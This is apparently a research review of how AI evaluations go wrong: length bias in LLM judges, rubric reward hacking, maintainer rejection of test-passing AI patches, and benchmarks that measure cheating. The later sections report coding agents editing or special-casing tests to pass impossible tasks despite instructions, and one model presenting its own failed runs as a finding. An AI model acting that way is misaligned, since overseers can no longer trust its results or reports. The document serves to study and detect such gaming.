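In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a similar correction for Chatbot Arena, called style control. The site's ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. Style control adds four features to the regression: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (a value of 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02).

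Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length had the largest effect of the four style features. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

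Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of length from the effects of everything that comes with it. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and probably gets more of them right, and the regression may count some of that benefit as style. Features other than the four they measured might also win votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models on the site had become more expressive.

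### Length bias in recent judging models

Recent studies have reached different conclusions about whether judging models still favor longer answers. The most reassuring result comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges released up to April 2026. It used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with pairs of answers that experts have compared. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero.

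*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges strongly favoured longer summaries. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge chose a winner, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The correlation between length difference and verdict was about 0.25.

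GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were judges in both studies, so the choice of models doesn't explain this disagreement. The difference in task might. A longer summary of an article usually covers more of it, whereas a longer chat answer may only be wordier. Even so, the correlation of almost zero on MT-Bench is odd, because *InspectorRAGet* (2024) had earlier reported that length correlated strongly with win rate on the same benchmark, whether the judges were human experts or GPT-4. Averages over many answers can show a strong pattern that is faint in single verdicts, which may account for some of the difference. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one prompt and one way of measuring the bias.

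*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding separately from content. When the longer answer was just an expanded version of the shorter one, three of the five judges favoured it, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12.

The bias is reversed in some reward models, which score answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was wordy, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. Several newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One based on Llama scored 81.2% with concise correct answers and 56.2% with wordy ones. When the researchers removed the influence of length from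 DeBERTa, its accuracy fell to about 46% in both cases, slightly worse than guessing, so its scores had apparently depended on little except length.

Correcting every judge for a bias toward long answers would therefore make some current judges worse. Anyone who relies on a judge needs to test it on the kind of text it will score. Long documents need a separate test, since *MMReview* (2025) found that models reviewing scientific papers tended to give longer papers higher scores, which did not match the human reviewers.

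### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Real rubrics often resemble the chest-pain example. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues sorted about 13,000 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone.

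They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score well on such rubrics. During training, its average answer to a medical question grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A panel of three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original's. The panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

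The instructions for the comparison without the rubric probably exaggerate this reversal. The judges had to count false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it made the judges likely to mark longer answers down.

As the trained model's answers came to include more of the content that the rubric rewarded, they made more correct claims and more wrong ones, but the share of wrong claims did not grow. The larger number of wrong claims still matters, because a reader who acts on even one is worse off.

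#### HealthBench and its length penalty

HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark in the same family, deducts points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = *s* − *c*(ℓ − 2000),

where *s* is the share of rubric points earned, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters and *c* is 0.0000294. Every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 cost 2.9 points out of 100, and shorter answers get a bonus. For HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of questions, the report uses a steeper rate of 7.8 points per 1,000 characters.

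Adjusting for length can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25 with answers of about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.21 with answers of about 1,700. On rubric points alone, KMed-31B would lead with about 41.7 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.9.

Length can also account for much of an apparent improvement. In *MeditronFO* (2026), extra medical training raised the HealthBench score of the model Apertus-70B by 10.0 points and made its answers about 1,800 characters longer. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

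### Long research reports

Models that search the web and write research reports have the most room to add text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on a collection of 200 such reports. The median report had about 9,600 tokens, and the longest had about 158,000.

*DEER* (2025) compared word counts with quality scores for 800 reports and found little association, either overall or within most of its 50 tasks. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) classified the mistakes that judges made on research reports. In 7.7% of these mistakes, judges confused length, organisation or formatting with quality. They more often used criteria that departed from the rubric.

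*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether padding raises a report's score. Its 8,160 yes-or-no checks, derived from 3,079 Chinese financial reports, cover points such as whether a report compares a company with named competitors. The judge must cite the passage that meets each check. Longer reports tended to score higher, but making a report 40% longer with padding did not detectably raise its score. Deleting relevant analysis did lower the score. This suggests that the longer reports scored higher because they contained more of the required analysis.

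However, the completeness score in *RubricAtlas* measures only whether the analysis is present, not whether its facts or reasoning are correct. The design protects against empty text but not against the long chest-pain answer. A report that compared a company with its competitors using invented figures could still pass the check.

### When the longer answer is better

The main objection to correcting for length is that it removes real quality, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. In *Judging the Judges*, all five judges, including those that favoured padded answers, chose a complete answer over a truncated version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

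A regression can't make this distinction because it uses only the lengths and verdicts. As with the step-by-step explanations on Chatbot Arena, it may treat real quality as an effect of length and remove it.

A correlation between length and score doesn't necessarily show that graders reward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six marked the answers against rubrics. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, not for their length.

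That is a plausible reading, but the comparison involves only two models. If Sonnet's answers were otherwise slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have offset that unnoticed. The rubrics were also unusually strong, because most questions came with an official answer. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answer, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks and the judges agreed much less.

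The objection is a good reason to distrust corrections based only on correlations. It doesn't apply to experiments that add words without adding content, such as the repetitive-list test. These experiments are the best way to find out whether a judge needs correcting.

### Remedies and how to game them

Correcting for length by regression takes little compute and works on existing verdicts, but a model's developer can manipulate the data it uses. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the opponent's and about as long. The model then lost nearly every comparison, but the regression attributed the losses to length because they coincided with short answers. The correction raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A simpler correction,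 which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far more vulnerable to the same trick, with a gain of 40.8 points.

Less blatant methods also work. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the answer length requested.

A **length limit** avoids the need to estimate what length is worth. It has to be enforced, because models often miss a requested word count. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 7% to 60%, depending on the model, so a program counted the words and sent each draft back until it fitted. With the limit, the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs, compared with 74% without it.

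Other weaknesses then became more visible. When judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the two summaries changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs. Letting judges declare a tie and making them assess each criterion separately reduced these disagreements by 44% to 65%. A length limit also suits summaries better than open questions, where nobody knows the right length in advance. A model can still fill the allowed space with as many claims as possible.

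A **deduction per character**, as in HealthBench Professional, lets the writer decide whether more text will gain more points than it loses. Developers can tune their systems to that deduction. *MDIA* (2026) instructed its medical system, made of several cooperating agents, to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. Under the formula, the reduction in length alone adds 4.7 points. The penalty is partly meant to encourage shorter answers, but *MDIA* also found that answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest rubric scores, because they left out things the rubric required.

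Because short answers get a bonus, an empty answer that earns no rubric points would get an adjusted score of 5.9 on HealthBench Professional, and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard at the steeper rate. A benchmark can easily prevent this by giving no bonus to answers that earn no points.

**Penalties for wrong claims** address the problem in the chest-pain example more directly. The long answer scores lower than the focused one if graders deduct more than a fifth of a point for each wrong claim. Graders can also measure both precision (the share of claims that are correct) and recall (the share of items worth credit that the answer includes). F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table adds two answers designed to exploit these rules. One gives a single cause that is certainly right. The other is the long answer with fifty trivially true statements added, such as "the heart pumps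 blood".

| Answer | Points for items named | Points after losing 0.25 per wrong claim | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Long | 9 | 4 | 31% | 90% | 0.46 |
| One safe item | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Long, with fifty truisms | 9 | 4 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |

Precision alone would reward saying almost nothing. F1 prevents that, but the truisms make length an advantage again and give the worst answer the highest score. A grader could count only claims on the rubric as correct, but it would then also penalize useful information that the rubric's author didn't think of. Truisms don't affect the flat penalty, but a model can avoid it by being vague, since a claim like "some cases may involve the lungs" is hard to call wrong.

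All of these rules also depend on a judge that detects errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained their model with GPT-4o-mini checking answers against the rubric, the stronger panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A weak judge is unlikely to be much better at detecting false claims than missing ones.

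Some graders go further and give a zero to any answer that contains a dangerous mistake. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this for safety-critical errors and also adjusts for length, so adding correct claims can't offset a dangerous one. The rule still rewards caution, because an answer with fewer definite claims has fewer chances to trigger the zero.

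*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) checks research reports for repetition by comparing pairs of paragraphs, and checks claims against their sources. This would catch a repeated list and many invented facts. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the report's length, so the method compares at most 30. In a report with 100 paragraphs, that is less than 1% of the 4,950 pairs.

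## What reviewers find in code that passed

In most shared software projects, a maintainer (a developer who looks after the project) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code. A maintainer can reject a change that passes every test because it fixes the wrong thing, breaks something the tests don't cover, or works correctly but would be hard to edit later.

### Fifteen submissions from 2025

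METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, is now dated, but it clearly shows what a test suite can leave out. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js (15 tasks) and the Python testing tool hypothesis (3 tasks). The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent never saw the tests, which came from the developers' solutions.

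The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes, including the four that had passed their tests.

| Problem | Concerns | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | Behaviour | 100% | 25% |
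| Too few tests of its own | Completeness | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | Completeness | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | Mostly style | 73% | 75% |
| Verbose, brittle or hard to read | Mostly style | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing submissions did the wrong thing. The other problems were about as common among submissions that passed as among those that failed, though four is a tiny sample.

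METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission fit to merge. That is about a third of the time the original developer spent, so the agent's work may still have been useful. The estimates are rough and came from people other than the original developers.

One task was to write a function that cuts up a string by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. The agent's version is about twice as long as the developer's. It sets a count to one more than the number of breaks between characters, then checks whether the count is zero, which it never can be. No test could reveal this, because no input makes the line that handles zero run. The line is harmless, but the next person to read the function has to work that out.

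Both projects are large and have high standards for documentation and testing, and METR used a basic agent without much tuning. The maintainers of a small company's internal tool might have accepted some of these submissions.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR (2026) repeated the exercise with more models and four real maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects from which the now-retired SWE-bench Verified took its issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the newest model is more than a year old.

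METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from a model. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This excluded the only complaint that had applied to all four passing submissions in 2025.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. On average they rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over minor problems.

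METR corrects for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. If maintainers accept 34 of 100 AI patches that passed the tests, the corrected acceptance rate is 50%. After the correction, METR still finds that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Without it, the figure would be between half and two thirds.

The correction works if maintainers are equally strict with good patches from people and from models, and never accept a bad one. It also depends on a sample of only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected figure in the example between 62 and 42. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers might also have recognised human patches that were already in the project, which would raise the 68% and make the AI patches look worse than they are.

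For each rejection, the maintainer chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality**: the patch doesn't properly fix the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code**: the patch fixes the issue but damages something else.
- **Code quality**: the patch is verbose, or ignores the project's conventions.

Patches in the first two groups behave incorrectly, so they are false passes in the ordinary sense. Those in the last group work as the tests indicated, but the maintainer objected to something the tests don't measure.

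The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many issues that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

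Maintainers also differed in strictness. After correction, their average score was 18 points below the test-based score for scikit-learn and 43 points below for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that person's high standards.

The tests seem to have rarely rejected correct patches. Tests taken from pull requests are prone to this error because, as OpenAI points out, developers wrote them to validate one particular change. But when METR checked a small set of failed patches, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues.

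The agents had one try and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors nearly always can. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The changes were also small. The human patches in the sample altered about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers could read every line, which they could not do with a program of 20,000 lines.

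### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Benchmark scores still diverge from human judgement for current models, although the best recent evidence is mostly about research work, not code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% under hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

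*We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), explains the scoring in an earlier round. They graded each model's output against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes, and the items the model got right may be the easy ones. That round used 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

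Some of the faults were substantive. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Other faults were in presentation, such as a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was too crowded to read. The models under review did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

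"None met the standard" sounds worse than it is, partly because the rule is as strict as requiring a program to pass every test. The choice of tasks also contributes. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the set once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. With so few tasks, a handful could also account for much of the 17 points.

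### How code builds up over repeated changes

A 17-line patch hardly changes a program's structure, but the structure does change as an agent keeps adding to its own code. Most benchmarks stop after the first version.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems that arrive in a total of 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic repairs, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python into every part of the first version has a lot to rewrite.

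At each stage the agent gets the new specification and its earlier code, but has no memory of writing that code. The agent never sees the tests. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and the earlier ones.

#### Two measures of mess

The first measure, structural erosion, is about complexity piling up in a few functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as "if" statements and loops. Each function *f* gets a mass:

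mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, and the large one has 20 × 10 = 200. Erosion is 200/360, or 56%. A new feature then needs ten more decisions and about 45 lines. If the agent puts them all in the large function, its mass rises to 360 and erosion to 69%. If it writes five new functions with two decisions and nine lines each, erosion falls to 49%, though the program may behave the same either way.

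Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate code elsewhere in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as rebuilding a list by hand where one standard command would do.

#### What happened to the programs

None of the 15 models passed every test on any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% if tests from earlier stages don't count. Orlanski and colleagues had removed any problem that leading agents could solve in one go, so the low scores are unsurprising, and newer models may well do better.

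Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, when one shared helper would have been enough. Most of the growth in verbosity came from this kind of duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of the wasteful patterns barely changed.

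Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, while the human projects averaged 0.19 and 0.34. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones, so the difference doesn't come just from comparing agents' code with unusually polished software.

I doubt part of this, because the 137 patterns came partly from watching what agents do, so they probably match agents' bad habits more often than people's. Erosion doesn't have that problem. The paper also reports that agents' code gets worse five to seven times as fast per step as the human projects' code, but the steps are very different. For an agent, a step adds a feature to a small, young program. For the human projects, a step is the stretch between two randomly chosen commits (saved changes), which could be a day's work or a year's. It is safer to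 compare how often the code got worse at all. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53%, or about half, of the human projects.

Benchmarks can check for some of these faults. *SlopCodeBench* measures whole programs, while *Needle in the Repo* (2026) uses 21 small C++ tasks to examine single edits. A patch can pass its tests and still duplicate existing logic, bypass a component built for the purpose, or spread a small feature across unrelated files. The tasks check for problems like these across nine aspects of maintainability.

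### AI-written code in real projects

Measurements of real projects are much less alarming. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found far more duplication in human-written files than in AI-generated ones. In the human files, 27.57% of lines were duplicates, mostly of code in other files. The study took up to two human files for each AI file, which makes matches between human files easier to find, but the result held when this was checked. AI files had slightly more copied passages per file (0.504 against 0.448) and more comments.

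These conditions differ from those in *SlopCodeBench*, which may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. In *SlopCodeBench*, an agent works alone, with no reviewer and no request for tidy code. In a real project, someone may have trimmed the AI's code before merging it or rejected it entirely, and only merged code gets measured.

Whole projects don't seem to have deteriorated much either. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) compared Java and Python projects across three eras and counted code smells, which are signs of poor design such as overlong functions. The median density of smells fell by about a sixth in the Java projects, to 0.378, and by about a third in the Python ones, to 0.197. Orlanski and colleagues, however, found a slight rise in median erosion in 321 human projects with enough commits before and after January 2024. The rise was 0.014,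 about half of what an agent's program gains in a single stage. Neither result can be attributed to AI, because many other things changed over the same years.

Code that is hard to maintain should need more maintenance, and a few studies have looked for this effect directly. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), AI-generated files received about half as many commits as human-written ones in their first month, and a similar number in the long run. The study concludes that agents' code puts no immediate, severe burden on developers. That may be right, but people also leave a file alone when it doesn't matter much or when they would rather not change it.

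In any case, such figures depend on how researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the same code by Devin, a coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner. Individual projects also show opposite results. In one, people or agents later modified 17.2% of the lines that an AI had written under supervision and 93.2% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, though there were only 30 AI lines.

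*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that they typically infer maintainability from properties of the code, such as code smells, and don't measure the work of maintaining it later. *SlopCodeBench* also relies on a proxy, its erosion score, which an agent could lower by splitting one long function into ten pieces that make sense only together.

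### More code than anyone can read

The METR studies show how much a careful reader can find in a small patch, but reading is also the first step to become impractical as the volume of code grows. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 620 hours, or more than 15 working weeks, to read the 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 built a copy of gotree in 14 hours, and reading it at the same pace would take about 53 hours if it is as long as the original.

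Few people will read a large volume of code closely, which leaves only the tests to check it. Wrong behaviour and clutter that a maintainer would have caught then get through. Duplication makes this worse, because a reviewer has to compare the copies to see whether they are the same, and a bug fixed in one may remain in another.

*Can We Measure Software Slop?*, a personal blog post, defines slop as code that nobody has reviewed or verified, so even a well-written program can be slop. This is an odd use of the word, but it emphasizes attention, which is scarce.

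### Whether unread code is a problem

Code that is unpleasant to read may not be a problem if no person will ever read it. On this view, thorough tests establish that the program works, and an agent will make any changes it needs later. In 2025, METR raised the possibility that documentation and tidy code matter less to AI systems, which write quickly and remember a lot, though it thought this somewhat unlikely.

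*SlopCodeBench* contains some support for it. Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid verbose and over-engineered code. With GPT-5.5, average erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages solved also fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each stage cost 11% more. The tidier programs were no easier to extend, at least over the three to eight stages of these problems, which suggests that messy code wasn't what made the agents fail. The instructions also mostly failed to stop the code from getting worse from stage to stage.

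Sourcery's *Does Working with Bad Code Make Agents Worse?*, a small trial by a software vendor, had mixed results. Complexity seemed to affect agents much as it affects people, but code smells mostly didn't.

Practitioners tend to be more concerned. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, argues that poor internal quality hampers agents in much the same way as people. For example, an agent working in a tangled program may look in the wrong place. Early signs of trouble are small adjustments that require edits to more and more files, and changes that break things that used to work. In *SlopCodeBench*, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. This is consistent with the article's argument, but an agent has to read more in a bigger program even if the program is well built.

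People also still need to read the code at times. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* gives debugging and audits for legal compliance as examples, and adds that clear code spares agents from reading material they don't need.

So far, agents do little of the maintenance on the code they write. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. Devin often modified its own code again, typically within three days, but in a sample of 20 such commits, 14 were part of the original job. This could change quickly as more teams hand whole projects to agents.

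Thorough testing is the harder condition to meet. The maintainers in METR's study found that some patches that passed the tests didn't fix the issue or broke something else. Better tests could have caught these, but someone has to think of them. ProgramBench's generated suite, with hundreds of tests per program, still ran less than half of the lines in FFmpeg. An agent that later edits the lines it missed will get no warning if it breaks something.

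So the reply answers complaints about style reasonably well, but not complaints about wrong behaviour. Even on style, it depends on how such programs hold up over years of changes, and *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the long-term effects as still poorly understood.

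## Finding false passes, and how often current models produce them

Researchers can add the missing tests later and count how many accepted programs fail them. They can also set tasks that no program can pass without cheating, ask a second model to read the code, attack the tests, or search the agents' logs. These methods measure different things, and the published cheating rates for GPT-5 range from under 1% to over 90%.

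### Stronger test suites

Researchers strengthen a test suite by writing extra tests based on the task, the developers' own fix and the patches that agents have submitted. They keep the tests that the developers' fix passes, then rerun the agents' patches on the strengthened suite.

*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write the extra tests and also repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 176 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The two leading agents on Verified, from Amazon and devlo, had passed 55% and 54.2% of the 500 tasks. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo's lost three, which by subtraction leaves them tied at 268.

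*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched much harder for false passes. Its software first traces which lines in the same function or class affect the repaired lines or depend on them. A language model then writes tests for any of those lines that no existing test runs. Next, a model writes altered fixes that are wrong but still pass, and the researchers use each one to create a test that rejects it. Three models vote on whether each altered fix is wrong. If a correct alternative fails a test, a model loosens the test.

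This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2% for *UTBoost*. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or about one in five. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. The *UTBoost* tests had lowered the same agent's score by only one point, so the number of false passes found depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searches for them. Yu and colleagues could also strengthen a similar share of tasks in a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark that is more difficult for models doesn't necessarily have better tests.

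One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches from agents skipped this step but still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. All 25 failed the new test, which uses other kinds of values, such as a whole number.

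Whether those patches are wrong is debatable. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, and a reviewer might accept a patch that assumes all passwords are text. A test built around the developers' fix can require details that nobody asked for. The checks on alternative fixes should catch some of these cases, but those checks also rely on models' judgement.

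Stronger tests can still miss a lot. The tracing stops at the edge of a function or class, so it may miss damage elsewhere in the program. More browser tests would not have exposed the unused library code that Ma and colleagues found by disabling parts of it. METR's maintainers also rejected some passing patches for style faults, which no test measures.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be too strict and reject correct solutions, which adding more tests doesn't fix. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit found this problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that it affected at least 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks audited.

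That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent can solve one of these tasks correctly and still fail because it chose a different name or error message from the developers. It can also pass by reproducing the published fix from memory. Near the top of the leaderboard, a few more solved tasks may reflect better guesses about unstated details rather than better programming. Together with the one in five passing patches that failed stronger tests, these problems mean the benchmark's scores could be too high or too low.

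SWE-bench Pro, the replacement, had similar problems. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the benchmark's maintainers later repaired or removed 480 of the 731, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan tested 100 tasks from the repaired version and still found 23 whose tests accept a wrong patch.

### Impossible tasks

With an ordinary benchmark, someone has to work out which passes are false. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making every honest pass impossible. It changes a test in a working task so that the test contradicts the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that doubles a number, a test might require 5 for an input of 2. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

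The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single test has the wrong expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy, so the function would have to return, for example, both 4 and 5 for the same input. The tasks came from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. They removed the changes that didn't meet this condition, which were 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

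The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The 76% may include some honest confusion. In a large project with a vague bug report, a programmer who finds one odd test may reasonably assume that the test's author knew something the report left out. This explanation is less plausible for the conflicting version, because no ordinary function can satisfy both tests.

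The wording of the instructions made much more difference on the short problems than on SWE-bench. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strict one, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Cheating also depended on agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but lowered scores on the original, possible tasks. Read-only access restored those scores and prevented test editing, Claude models' main way of cheating, but it did not stop special-casing.

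This method gives an unusually clean measurement of how often a model will break its instructions to get a pass. It doesn't show how many passes on a normal benchmark are false, because a model that cheats only when it is stuck will cheat far more often on tasks designed to leave it stuck.

### Models that read the code

A judging model can classify finished code as cheating or an honest attempt. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026, first posted in November 2025) compared such judges with hidden tests. The study gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the tests were easy to read or edit. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, to use as the hidden tests.

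The judge received the problem and the final program, and classified the program as reward hacking, an honest attempt or a "heuristic" solution, such as a program that solves small cases properly and returns 0 for all large ones. People then reviewed the submissions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged.

On the clearly worded problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Gabor and colleagues found that the hidden tests added little. Their figures imply that, across three coding agents, nine programs for clear problems passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts with a mistake, three were heuristic solutions, and two contained stored answers. Three other heuristic solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests.

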